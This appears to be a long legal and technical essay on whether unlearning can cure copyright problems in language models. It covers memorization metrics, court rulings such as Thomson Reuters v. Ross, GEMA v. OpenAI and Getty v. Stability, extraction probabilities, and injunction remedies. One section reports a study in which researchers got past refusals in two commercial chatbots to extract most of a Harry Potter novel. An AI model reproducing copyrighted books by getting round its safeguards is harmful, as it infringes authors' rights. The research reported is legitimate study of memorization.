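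Benchmarks that report averages can miss a single memorized passage. Suppose an examiner divides a 100,000-word novel into 333 passages of about 300 words, and the model can still recite one of them after unlearning. That passage raises the average score by at most 0.3 points out of 100. In the MUSE news experiment, even the reference model scored 20.8 for verbatim overlap, so such a small difference would be easy to miss. An expert report for a copyright case would have to include the worst passages as well as the mean, and someone who knows the book would have to judge how important those passages are.

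### Headnote by headnote

Ross Intelligence was a startup whose search engine answered legal questions with passages from judicial opinions. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, refused to license Westlaw's content to Ross because it was a competitor. Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from a company called LegalEase to train its search engine. Each memo contained a legal question and several passages from opinions, graded by how well they answered it. The memo writers worked from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in an opinion, though LegalEase had told them not to simply paste the headnotes in.

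Nobody owns the text of US judicial opinions, and a question in a memo might resemble a headnote because both drew on the same opinion. Bibas therefore compared each question with both the headnote and the opinion. The real examples are under seal, so he made one up from a well-known Supreme Court passage on originality. The opinion has a 37-word sentence, the headnote shortens it to 18 words, and the question is the headnote with "Does" in front and "means" changed to "mean." By the word-matching method behind ROUGE-L, the question reproduces 17 of the headnote's 18 words in order (a recall of 0.94), but only 13 of the opinion's 37 (0.35). An overlap metric works well here because it helps show which of two possible sources the writer used.

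Thomson Reuters accused Ross of infringing 21,787 headnotes. Judge Bibas examined 2,830 for which Ross's own expert had said that the questions closely resembled the headnotes and that the headnotes differed significantly from the opinions. He went through them one by one and found that Ross had infringed 2,243, about 79%. In his view, these were so obvious that no reasonable jury could disagree, because the question closely followed the wording of the headnote but not that of the opinion. The others had to go to trial. The standard for substantial similarity was whether an ordinary user of the product would find the texts similar, and Bibas noted that, as a lawyer and judge, he was an ordinary user of headnotes.

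The harder issue was how much of a headnote copyright protects. In the invented example, 13 of the 17 matching words also appear in the opinion, in the same order. If a court filtered those out word by word, only four would remain. Bibas compared the editor to a sculptor, who creates a work by choosing what to cut from a block of marble. On this view, even a headnote that quotes an opinion verbatim is original, because the editor chose those words. He rejected the merger defense because there are many ways to express a point of law. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the judges got merger wrong. The objection has some merit where a headnote states a legal rule that can be worded in only a few ways. Bibas required closer similarity for such works, but that only partly answers the objection.

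Ross appealed before any trial, and on September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, affirmed. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that the headnotes are original enough for copyright and that Ross's use of them was not fair. Bibas had sent the court two questions, which concerned originality and fair use, not how to measure substantial similarity. On appeal, Ross did not dispute that LegalEase and its subcontractor had copied headnotes, or that Ross was responsible for what they did. The court did not address whether the Key Number System, Westlaw's subject index, is original, because Ross had never argued the point. The appeal also did not resolve several matters that Bibas had left for a trial in 2025, including whether some of the 2,243 copyrights had expired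 and what should happen with the other headnotes.

Both judges stressed that Ross's system was not generative, since it only returned existing passages. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect litigants to test the reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents rights holders, takes the view stated in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

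The similarity in this case was between the headnotes and the training material. This matters for unlearning because Ross would have lost even with a perfect score on any test of outputs. No user of Ross ever saw a headnote, and Bibas counted this in Ross's favor when he considered how much of the work Ross had used, one of the four factors in fair use. Ross still lost because it had built a commercial competitor to Westlaw.

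### Plot summaries in New York

Plaintiffs who claim that new text from a generative model infringes their copyright have had to show that particular outputs resemble their works. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors argued in 2023 that everything Meta's LLaMA model wrote was an infringing derivative of the books it had trained on. Judge Vince Chhabria, in San Francisco, dismissed that claim because the authors had not identified any output that resembled their books.

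The *New York Times* avoided this problem by filing many examples in which OpenAI's models repeated its articles almost word for word, which left little doubt about similarity. On April 4, 2025, Judge Sidney Stein in New York allowed the *Times* and other newspapers to proceed with claims that users had obtained infringing outputs and that OpenAI and Microsoft were partly responsible.

On October 27, 2025, in *In re OpenAI*, Stein ruled on outputs that did not repeat the original text. A group of authors had complained about ChatGPT's detailed summary of George R.R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and its ideas for sequels to his books. Stein refused OpenAI's request to dismiss the claim, because a reasonable jury could find the outputs substantially similar to Martin's work. They followed his plot, characters and themes, and so conveyed the overall feel of the original. Two weeks later, Judge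 Colleen McMahon of the same court let news publishers proceed against the AI company Cohere over summaries of their articles, because the summaries went beyond restating facts and could have taken the publishers' expression.

Neither judge found that anyone had infringed. At that stage of a lawsuit, a judge assumes that what the plaintiff says is true and decides only whether the claim could succeed. Stein also did not decide whether fair use applied. That question matters a lot for summaries, because encyclopedia entries and book reviews can also retell plots, and if every detailed summary were unlawful, much ordinary writing about books would be too.

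The rulings still fit older Second Circuit law. In 1993 that court held that a guidebook to the television series *Twin Peaks* infringed because it retold the episodes in great detail. In *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998), it held that a book of 643 trivia questions about the comedy *Seinfeld* also infringed. The publisher argued that the questions were only about facts, but the judges replied that the "facts" of an invented story are its writers' creation.

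Because of that distinction, a benchmark's knowledge score means something different for news than for fiction. In MUSE, a model that had almost stopped reciting news articles could still answer questions about them. A newspaper doesn't own the events it reports, so this may be legally harmless. The same score on questions about a novel would show that the model has kept invented characters and events. One right answer is too little to infringe, but a model that can answer several hundred such questions may also be able to write the kind of summary Stein thought a jury should consider.

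### Recognizable elements in EU law

In EU copyright law, which has no doctrine called substantial similarity, the Court of Justice looks for the original elements of a work in the alleged copy. Its interpretation of EU law binds the courts of all member states. In *Infopaq* (2009), a Danish company scanned newspaper articles for its clients, searched them for keywords, and printed each keyword with the five words before and after it. The Court held that an extract of eleven words can be a reproduction in part if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation, which a single word never does. It left the Danish courts to decide whether these extracts met this condition.

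*Pelham* (2019) concerned a two-second sample from a Kraftwerk recording. The Court held that even a very short sample reproduces part of a recording, unless the person using it has changed it so much that listeners can't recognize it. The right at issue belonged to the recording's producers. It protects their investment and does not depend on originality, so the rule does not automatically apply to a sentence from a novel.

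The Court gave a more general answer on December 4, 2025, in *Mio and konektra*, two joined cases about furniture. To find infringement, a court has to determine whether someone has recognizably reproduced creative elements of the protected work. The same overall impression is not enough, and the work's degree of originality doesn't matter.

American practice differs on both points. An American jury may judge similarity by total concept and feel, while the *Mio* test requires that the copy reproduce specific creative elements. American courts also require closer similarity if a work has a thin copyright, whereas European courts give a modestly original work as much protection as a highly original one. But a work with few creative choices has fewer creative elements to reproduce, so the practical difference may be smaller than it sounds.

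Eleven words is also far below the roughly 37 that researchers require to rule out chance, but that convention is for establishing whether copying took place. If other evidence, such as training records, proves copying, European law sets no minimum length below which an extract cannot infringe.

### A list and a plot

Two invented outputs show that word overlap can diverge from both legal tests. Suppose a schoolboy in the novel recites the fifty US states in alphabetical order, and the model, asked to continue the scene, prints the list. The output is a verbatim match of 60 words, with a ROUGE-L score of 1.0, and is long enough to pass the usual threshold for extraction. But the states are facts, and alphabetical order is not a creative choice. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court denied protection to an alphabetical telephone directory for this reason. An American court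 would filter the list out, and a European court would find no creative element in it. The match also isn't good evidence that the model memorized the novel, since the same list is in thousands of other documents.

Now suppose that another scene reads as follows:

> Marta found the lighthouse keeper's ledger under the stairs. Every drowned sailor was in it, each entered a day before his ship went down. The last name was her brother's, and the ink was still wet.

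The model writes:

> A widow finds a harbor master's diary behind a chimney. It lists men lost at sea, each entry dated the evening before the man's death. The last page has an entry for her own sibling, and the ink is still wet.

The longest series of words the two passages share in the same order is "it … her," which is two words out of 36, for a recall of 0.06. An automatic filter for copied text would let this through. If this were the only similar scene, the developer could argue that a book that foretells deaths is just an idea. But if the output continued this way for thirty scenes, with the same plot turns in the same order and the same relationships among the characters, an American jury could find it substantially similar. In Europe, the novelist could make a good case that her creative elements are recognizable despite the new words.

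Scharrenberg and Sun (2025), in *Copyright Infringement by Large Language Models in the EU*, argue that a high ROUGE-L score may reveal overlap, but a low one doesn't guarantee that a text is lawful. They add that a developer usually can't prove that its model will never produce an infringing output. They propose that lawyers and engineers develop benchmarks together, and that courts accept reproducible technical evidence instead of expecting certainty. A long match can also be lawful, as the list of states shows. If developers had to remove every long match, they would spend effort on text that the law leaves free.

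### Grading style with a language model

In the experiment on Dutch literature mentioned in the previous section, Scharrenberg and Sun try to catch outputs like the ledger scene. Their framework, PSALM, has ten evaluators, each of which uses the language model GPT-5-nano to compare two passages. Six grade similarity in style, voice, characters, plot, sequence of scenes and invented world. The other four grade whether an exception might apply for parody, pastiche or quotation, or whether the similarities are only stock elements.

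Each evaluator breaks its subject into parts. For writing style, the judge model separately assesses vocabulary, sentence structure, rhythm, rhetorical patterns, paragraph organization, and tone. It gives vocabulary and sentence structure 20–25% of the weight each and tone about 5%, then picks one of five verdicts, scored 0 ("clearly different"), 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, and 1 ("near-identical").

They took works by eleven Dutch authors from before 1900, had language models translate excerpts into modern Dutch and English, and wrote a prompt for each excerpt that asked for such a scene. This gave about 500 pairs of prompts and excerpts. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on all of them, then used NPO to unlearn about 130. These are the average scores on the works that the model was supposed to forget:

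| Similarity | Original model, English | Original model, Dutch | After fine-tuning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.97–1.00 | 0 for exact matches, 0.15–0.20 for looser overlap |
| Style and voice | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.97–1.00 | about 0.25–0.35 |
| Characters, plot, scenes, world | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.95–0.99 | about 0.15–0.35 |

After fine-tuning, the model recited its training excerpts almost word for word. High grades for style are expected at that point, since a copied passage has the same style and plot as its source. The last column is more informative because the copying has gone, but the grades for style and content are mostly still above those of the original model. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that the model did not return to its earlier state. Some outputs were still graded "very similar" or "near-identical" for their characters or invented world.

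Some of this residue may not be left over from training. The original model received prompts about general scenarios and themes, while the fine-tuned and unlearned models received the training prompts, which name characters, settings and events from the excerpt and ask for a scene in that style. A model that was never trained on the book would include some of those characters and settings by following the prompt. A fairer comparison would give the same prompts to a model fine-tuned only on the works to be retained, but the experiment has no such model. For English content, the scores after unlearning also overlap with the original score of 0.21. Scharrenberg and Sun cite a statistical table as evidence that unlearning did not return the models to their original state, but the table compares the unlearned models with the fine-tuned ones, on works that the models were supposed to retain.

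The PSALM paper reports other limits. Its judge model gave the expected score in about 95% of 250 trial gradings, but the paper's own test passages were written to fit its categories, so this shows only that the grading is consistent. The weights are the paper's own estimates. PSALM also compares only short excerpts, so it would miss a plot copied across a whole book, such as the thirty scenes in the example above.

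The legal basis is less secure than the title of the study suggests. Scharrenberg and Sun describe the EU standard as substantial similarity, but several of their criteria for characters, plot and stock elements come from American cases. For pastiche, they follow an advisory opinion by Advocate General Emiliou, which does not bind the courts. A weighted overall grade also does not fit *Mio and konektra* well. Many small resemblances in rhythm and sentence length could produce a high grade even if the output reproduces no creative element, and an output that copies one recognizable invention could still have a low average. Others may usually imitate general style, as opposed to the particular expression of a passage. A court could still use the separate grades for characters, scenes or plot to decide which outputs to read closely.

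Scharrenberg and Sun describe different positions a court might take on the similarity that remains after unlearning. A strict court would hold the developer liable for any output that reproduces protected expression, however hard the developer had tried to prevent it, and might consider those efforts only when choosing a remedy. A court concerned with the degree of similarity could accept the fall in average grades from about 1.0 to 0.3, especially if the remaining similarity came from stock elements. A regulator might look mainly at whether the developer had made reasonable efforts. The developer would cite the average grade, while the novelist would cite the few outputs in the same experiment that still scored near 1.

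## Is a model that can reproduce a work a copy of it?

Suppose the developer adds a filter that catches every output resembling the novel, including paraphrases like the one of the ledger scene. If copyright law concerned only a model's outputs, the novelist would have little left to sue over. But if the model could still produce the book without the filter, its weights may themselves be a copy, just as a DVD is a copy of a film even when nobody is playing it. In that case, the filter leaves the infringing copy unchanged, and the developer makes another each time it loads the weights onto another server. If it publishes the weights, it also distributes a copy to everyone who downloads them. To stop infringing, it would have to remove the novel from the weights or stop using them.

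Courts in London and Munich reached opposite conclusions about this a week apart, in November 2025.

### What US law calls a copy

Under the US Copyright Act, a copy is a material object in which a work is "fixed", and from which someone can perceive or reproduce the work "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device." A work is fixed if it is embodied stably enough to last more than a transitory period.

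Much of the statutory definition of a copy fits a model easily. The material object is the disk that holds the weights, which can stay unchanged for years. The statute allows for a work to be read with the aid of a machine, so the weights can qualify even though nobody can read a novel in them directly, as is also true of a compressed file. The machine doesn't have to show the same thing every time. In *Williams Electronics v. Artic* (1982), the Third Circuit held that a video game was fixed in its memory chips, even though the chips generated the images anew each time and the player's moves changed them.

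Whether a model "can" reproduce a work is a matter of probability. Because a language model samples its output randomly, it might produce a given page once in two attempts or once in a billion. A program that prints random letters would also produce any given novel eventually, but nobody would call that program a copy of the novel. The statute doesn't specify how likely reproduction must be for a work to count as reproducible. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) finds both the statute and the case law largely unhelpful on this question.

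US courts have not yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorized. Judges have rejected the broader claim that a model is a derivative work of everything it trained on, as Judge Chhabria did in *Kadrey*. The narrower claim, that a model contains particular works, has survived at least one early challenge. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let a group of visual artists pursue it against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. He saw no obstacle at that stage in the idea that a model might hold their pictures as mathematical representations. The U.S. Copyright Office said in its 2025 report on AI training that the answer depends on whether the weights have retained substantial protected expression. Neither Orrick nor the Office specified how likely a model must be to reproduce a work before it counts as a copy.

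### Nine songs in Munich

GEMA, the German collecting society that licenses music for songwriters and publishers, sued two OpenAI group companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* lists the songs, which include Kristina Bach's "Atemlos," Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken." The case concerned the models GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GEMA complained that ChatGPT returned large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to what Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) describes as simple user queries, which did little more than name a song and ask for its lyrics.

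On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on almost every point. The judges compared the lyrics with the models' outputs and found the lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. Citing computer-science research on memorization, they concluded that the models contained the lyrics in a form that could be reproduced.

EU law gives authors control over direct or indirect, temporary or permanent reproduction of their works, "by any means and in any form." The court held that this covers lyrics embodied in a model's parameters, even if they exist there only as probabilities and a reader needs the chatbot to see them. It held that the outputs infringed as well. OpenAI argued that users were responsible for the outputs, but the court disagreed because the prompts were so simple. OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed and trained the models, so the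 court found that the models "significantly influenced the outputs" (quoted in Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*).

OpenAI's main defense was the EU exception for text and data mining. It lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyze them automatically for information such as patterns, trends and correlations, unless the rights holder has opted out. The court accepted that the exception covers copies made while assembling a training set, but not lyrics that end up in the model. Commentators disagree about whether the judgment allows training itself under the exception. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, writes that the exception did not apply to training the model. Open Future (2025), in *GEMA v OpenAI*, takes the judgment to allow training under the exception as long as it does not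 lead to memorization. Open Future's reading is better in light of a later judgment by the same judges, described below.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, including by storing them on infrastructure in Germany, and to disclose how far it had used them. It also held the company liable for damages, which Bar and Bench's *Law and ChatGPT* puts at €4,620.70. GEMA lost only a side claim about the attribution of garbled lyrics to the songwriters.

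OpenAI had asked for six months to comply. The court refused because OpenAI had been at least negligent, having known since 2021 or earlier that its models might memorize training data. It also rejected the argument that the claim was disproportionate. An order of this kind requires a result and leaves the method to the company. A filter would deal with the outputs but not with the stored lyrics. OpenAI could comply with the part about storage by moving the models to servers outside Germany, without unlearning anything, although it would still have to keep the lyrics from users in Germany. (How courts enforce such orders is a matter for the next section.)

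The judgment isn't final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (August 19, 2026) also describes the OpenAI case as under appeal.

### A melody after 176 attempts

On July 31, 2026, GEMA won most of a second case before the same chamber of the Munich court, this time against Suno, an American company whose model turns short text prompts into songs. Conventus Law published a detailed analysis of the judgment. Suno had trained on millions of recordings, including six songs that GEMA represents, such as "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young." GEMA entered each song's lyrics with its title and a style, and repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times. GEMA's claim covered only the music, and its prompts left melody, harmony and rhythm to the model. Because the same words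 can be set to entirely different tunes, the court concluded that the familiar melodies must have come from the model, and it considered one matching output per song sufficient.

Suno replied that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court answered that GEMA had never claimed they held all of it, only these six songs. A model can be far too small to contain its training set and still have ample room for one book that appeared in it many times. A language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. A novel of 100,000 words takes up about 0.6 megabytes as plain text, or 0.0004% of that.

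Suno also argued that a reproduction must be stored at a stable, addressable location from which anyone can retrieve it again. The court compared the model to a progressively stored JPEG image, whose information is scattered through the file, and to an MP3 file, which discards detail that listeners won't miss. It considered the model's parameters stable enough and added that the law does not require a copy to be repeatable on demand. It also required the model to retain less than in the OpenAI case, where the judges had described the lyrics as taken over completely. It was enough that Suno's model had taken over part of each song's content.

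The judges explained that copyright does not restrict analyzing works, and that the text-mining exception covers the copies needed for that analysis. A model that memorizes works does more than analyze them. The judges added that if developers cannot prevent memorization with current technology, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. This gives developers a strong reason to want unlearning that demonstrably works, since it might let them argue that memorization is preventable. But unlearning would not undo the reproduction already made in the earlier version of the model.

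The 176 attempts are the weakest part of GEMA's evidence. Suno said GEMA had provoked the outputs. The court replied that repeating a prompt does not steer a model, because the probabilities are the same each time. That is correct, but each repetition is another chance for a coincidental match. A model not trained on a page of prose would not reproduce it by chance in billions of attempts. A short tune in a familiar style is easier to match by chance, so it would have been useful to know how often a model not trained on the song would produce something similar. The court refused to appoint an expert because Suno had neither engaged with the research in evidence nor offered another explanation. Suno could still appeal when the judgment came out. The court also held Suno's training in the United States unlawful under American law, but in that part of the ruling it left open whether the weights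 contained further copies.

### Does a model store anything?

Copyright lawyers heavily criticized the OpenAI judgment. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court found infringement in the mere possibility of reconstructing a work, although the model contains no physical copy of it. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* similarly argues that the court misread machine learning and mislabeled memorization as reproduction. Andres Guadamuz, in TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, objects to the word "storage." Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, questions whether a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive should count as a reproduction. Developers had made similar arguments before the case. Ana Ramalho, copyright counsel at Google, told a World Intellectual Property Organization meeting, in remarks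 published as *WIPO Conversations on AI*, that researchers use "memorization" to mean only a likelihood that outputs will resemble training data.

The claim that nothing is stored depends on describing weights as patterns or statistical correlations. That description is accurate, but as Cooper and Grimmelmann point out, anything can be described as patterns if the patterns are detailed enough. "Romances often end with a wedding" is a pattern that fits thousands of books, whereas a pattern specific enough to predict each successive word of one chapter fits only that chapter. The absence of readable text inside the model also proves little, because an encrypted file contains no readable text either.

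Wyczik's objection to relying on mere possibility is stronger. If any chance of producing a work made a model a copy, the random-letter program would be a copy of every book. The Munich court avoided this problem because it had actual outputs as evidence, but it did not say how likely an output has to be. Wyczik's point that memorization is incidental to training bears on exceptions and damages, not on whether a copy exists, because a developer can make a copy without intending to.

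### Getty's photographs in London

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in England for training Stable Diffusion on millions of its photographs. During the trial, Getty dropped its copyright claims about the training, which had taken place outside the United Kingdom, and about the outputs. Its main remaining copyright claim was about importing the model. English law forbids importing or distributing an article that one knows or has reason to believe is an infringing copy. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the model was such an article because training it in the United Kingdom would have involved copying the photographs.

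Mrs. Justice Joanna Smith decided the case on November 4, 2025. She accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, can be an "article." But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and that an article that has never contained the work cannot be one, even if someone copied the work while producing it. Stable Diffusion's weights did not store Getty's pictures and never had, so the claim failed. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal this point to the Court of Appeal. Lemley and Cooper, who checked their sources in late August 2026, still cite her judgment as the British decision on the point.

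The British and German rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the claimants argued different things. GEMA argued that the model contained particular lyrics and used the model's outputs as evidence. Getty accepted that the weights did not store its photographs but argued that this made no difference. A model can be a copy of a work it has memorized without being a copy of the millions of others it trained on. Stable Diffusion did memorize the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz, and a claim about that photograph would have raised an issue that Getty did not. Still, the British judge described such models in general as learning from images without storing them, so a later British claimant would need evidence about a specific work to overcome that description.

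The British judge gave weight to the fact that the model had *never* contained the works, which raises another difficulty for a developer that has tried to unlearn something. If the model once memorized the novel and the developer then removed it, a claimant could argue that this part of the judge's reasoning no longer protects the developer. The natural reply is that each version of the weights is a separate article, and that the new one must be judged by what it contains.

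### The first generative AI case in Luxembourg

The EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter for all member states, but its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v. Google*, is poorly suited to that. Like Company runs Hungarian news sites and sued over answers given by Google's chatbot Gemini. One answer summarized an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the answer gave the exact dimensions of a pool the article never mentioned. Like Company relies on a separate EU right that protects press publishers against certain online uses of their publications, not on copyright in its articles. Gemini can also retrieve web pages while answering, so such a summary may not draw on the model's weights at all.

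In his advisory opinion of November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar recommends that the judges decline to answer the two questions about training. Nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on these articles, and in his view training is not an online use of a press publication anyway. He still discusses the questions, but cautions that some of his views on these hypothetical matters are only provisional (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*).

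The part headed "The trained model in itself" belongs to this hypothetical discussion. It is in a chapter on the acts of reproduction involved in training, and the next chapter addresses whether the text-mining exception covers such acts. According to the Court's press release, published in Spanish as the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Advocate General considers that the exception generally permits using protected works for training. The press release does not mention memorization.

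A general rule of that kind is consistent with the Munich judgments if it covers only the copies made while producing a model. A memorized work in the weights would then remain outside the exception. If the rule also covers whatever the finished model retains, the judgments lose much of their basis, and a developer with lawful access to a novel would not need to remove it from the weights if the author had not opted out. The judges may leave this open, because if they follow Szpunar on admissibility, they will answer neither of the training questions. They were only beginning to deliberate in November. Germany's Federal Court of Justice also has a pending case about the text-mining exception, which concerns the image dataset LAION.

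Szpunar is more definite about outputs. He would hold a chatbot provider responsible if infringing answers are inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken suitable measures to counter them credibly and effectively. A good filter could therefore protect a developer from liability for outputs. The Munich judgments offer developers no comparable protection when a work is in the weights.

### How easy must extraction be?

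Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model which has memorized a work is a copy of it under US law. Their definition of memorization allows reconstruction by any means, so it doesn't matter whether ordinary users ever see the text. They reject a comparison with the video recorder, which the Supreme Court declined to treat as an infringing device in 1984, because a recorder comes empty and its owner decides what to copy. A model already contains the memorized works when users receive it.

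Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will be less strict, taking a functional approach and finding that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider this unsatisfying as policy and suggest changing the law. Mark Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these lawsuits, though he had no clients by July 2026. A. Feder Cooper co-wrote both articles. They are compatible because one defines a copy and the other predicts what courts will accept as one, but their standards would give very different results for a work that only a skilled examiner can recover.

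To say how easy extraction is, researchers calculate a probability. The probability that a model continues a prompt with one exact passage of 50 tokens is the product

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀,

where each factor is the probability of the right token once the earlier ones are in place. Anyone who has the weights can calculate *p* directly, without generating any text. As with leak@k, the probability that the passage appears at least once in *n* attempts, by one person or many, is

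1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a model has a 1% chance of reproducing a passage each time it is run (*p* = 0.01), the chance that it does so at least once in 100 runs (*n* = 100) is about 63%. Jamie Hayes and colleagues proposed this measure in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* because the older method ran the model once and recorded only whether the passage came out.

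Because *p* is a product of 50 token probabilities, it falls very quickly as they decrease. The next table shows the typical probability of each token and how many times one would have to prompt the model to have a 95% chance of seeing the passage.

| Typical probability per token | Probability of the whole passage | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 580 |
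| 0.8 | 0.0014% | about 210,000 |
| 0.3 | 7 × 10⁻²⁷ | about 4 × 10²⁶ |

These figures assume random sampling, but many services let users set the model to take the most likely token every time. If every token in the passage has a probability of 0.8, each is the most likely at its position, so the model will reproduce the passage on the first attempt. Extraction from the same weights would therefore look hopeless under one setting and trivial under the other. A court that adopted Lemley and Cooper's test would have to decide which settings count as straightforward, and how many attempts. GEMA's evidence against Suno would be a good test case, with one match in 176 attempts. A patient user could make that many attempts in an afternoon, but few would want to. The result suggests a rate of about 0.6%, although a single match is compatible with anything from roughly 0.01% to 2 or 3%.

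### Whole books

The 2025 study by Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues that extracted the first Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B used this method on more than a dozen models with published weights. The researchers moved through each book in small steps, gave the model 50 tokens at a time, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For 42% of the Harry Potter novel, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce such passages at least half the time, which requires a typical probability of about 98.6% per token. The share was 4.4% for Llama 1 65B, an earlier Meta model of similar size. Llama 3.1 70B also memorized Orwell's *1984* almost completely.

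Most books were not. The corresponding share in Llama 3.1 70B was 0.13% for *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*. So even if weights can be copies, a model may be a copy of one plaintiff's book and contain almost none of another's, and each author would need a separate measurement. For a little-known novel that appeared once or twice in the training data, there may be hardly any copying in the weights to unlearn.

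Commercial systems are harder to examine, because outsiders have no access to the weights and seldom see the probabilities. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) therefore relies on generated text. The experiment first tested whether each of four systems would continue a short passage from a book, then asked repeatedly for more. Two of the systems at first refused, and the researchers had to get around their safeguards. The score is the share of the book recovered in long, nearly exact blocks, so that scattered short matches don't count. These are the results for the first Harry Potter novel, on models that were current in 2025:

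| System | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? | Share of the book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% |

The settings differed between systems, so the table does not rank how much each model had memorized. GPT-4.1's result is the hardest to interpret because the model took many more attempts to get started and eventually refused to continue. The 4.0% could mean that its weights contained little of the book, or that they contained most of it and the refusals worked. A developer using a test like this to demonstrate unlearning would face the same ambiguity.

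The results also show why it matters whether a court tests the model alone or the whole system. Gemini and Grok continued the book without anyone defeating their safeguards, which looks like straightforward extraction under any reading of the phrase. Claude produced even more of the book, but only after someone deliberately defeated its safeguards. If the court counts those safeguards, the developer could argue that extraction was not straightforward. A developer that has published its model's weights could not make that argument.

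### How much of a passage is left?

Suppose the novelist's model originally gives each token of a key passage a typical probability of 0.99, and unlearning reduces this to 0.3. Before unlearning, four attempts would probably have been enough to produce the passage. Afterwards, all the computers in the world could not produce it by random sampling. Suppose also that a reference model, retrained without the passage, gives each token a probability of 0.1.

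A program that compresses text using a language model needs about −log₂ *p* bits to record a passage to which the model assigns probability *p*, because it has to store only what the model fails to predict. For this passage, it needs less than 1 bit with the original model, 87 with the unlearned one, and 166 with the reference. The original model therefore held about 165 bits of information about the passage beyond what general knowledge of English supplies, and the unlearned model still holds 79. By this measure, unlearning removed only about half of that information.

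A sampling test would indicate complete success. Under Lemley and Cooper's prediction, the model is probably no longer a copy of the passage. Under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, the answer depends on whether another method, such as quantization, brings back a near-exact text. The Munich court's reasoning leaves the novelist an argument, since it does not require repeatable reproduction and accepts that a model may take only part of a work. But GEMA proved memorization in both cases by showing the judges outputs, and the novelist would have no outputs to show.

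## What must be destroyed when a court or regulator orders deletion?

Suppose the novelist does have outputs to show and wins her case. The judge could let the developer keep using the model unchanged after paying for past copying, or could order it to keep the book out of the model's outputs, remove the book from the weights, or destroy the model. Whether unlearning would be enough depends mostly on the wording of the order.

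### What an American judge can order

Section 502 of the US Copyright Act lets a court issue an injunction, meaning an order to do something or to stop doing it, on reasonable terms to "prevent or restrain" infringement. A plaintiff who wins isn't automatically entitled to one. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case whose test courts also apply to copyright, the Supreme Court held that anyone who wants a permanent injunction must show that

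1. she has suffered an irreparable injury,
2. money would not adequately compensate her,
3. the balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an injunction, and
4. an injunction would not harm the public interest.

If the model outputs whole chapters, the novelist can argue that she is losing readers and will never be able to tell how many. If the book remains in the weights but a reliable filter keeps it out of the output, it is harder for her to show an injury that money can't repair. The other two factors depend on what she asks for. Blocking the text of one novel places little burden on the developer, while destroying a model that millions of people use would greatly harm both the developer and those people. A developer that advertises a cheap and reliable unlearning method weakens its case on hardship, because it can no longer argue that removing the book would mean losing the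 model.

Under Section 503(b), a court may order in a final judgment the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of copies made or used in violation of the owner's rights, and of molds, masters, tapes and "other articles by means of which such copies or phonorecords may be reproduced." If weights can be a copy, a model that infringes by containing the novel falls into the first category. If they can't, the novelist could argue that the model is like a mold, an article from which people make infringing copies. She would still have to show that the model can reproduce her book, but she could avoid much of the dispute over whether a model stores anything.

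The statute says "may," so a judge can refuse to order destruction, and "other reasonable disposition" allows a milder remedy. The House committee report on the 1976 Act explains that a court could dispose of infringing articles in a way that avoids needless waste. A developer could argue that removing one novel from a model serves this aim better than destroying the whole model. It could also argue that a model that can no longer reproduce the novel is not a mold for it.

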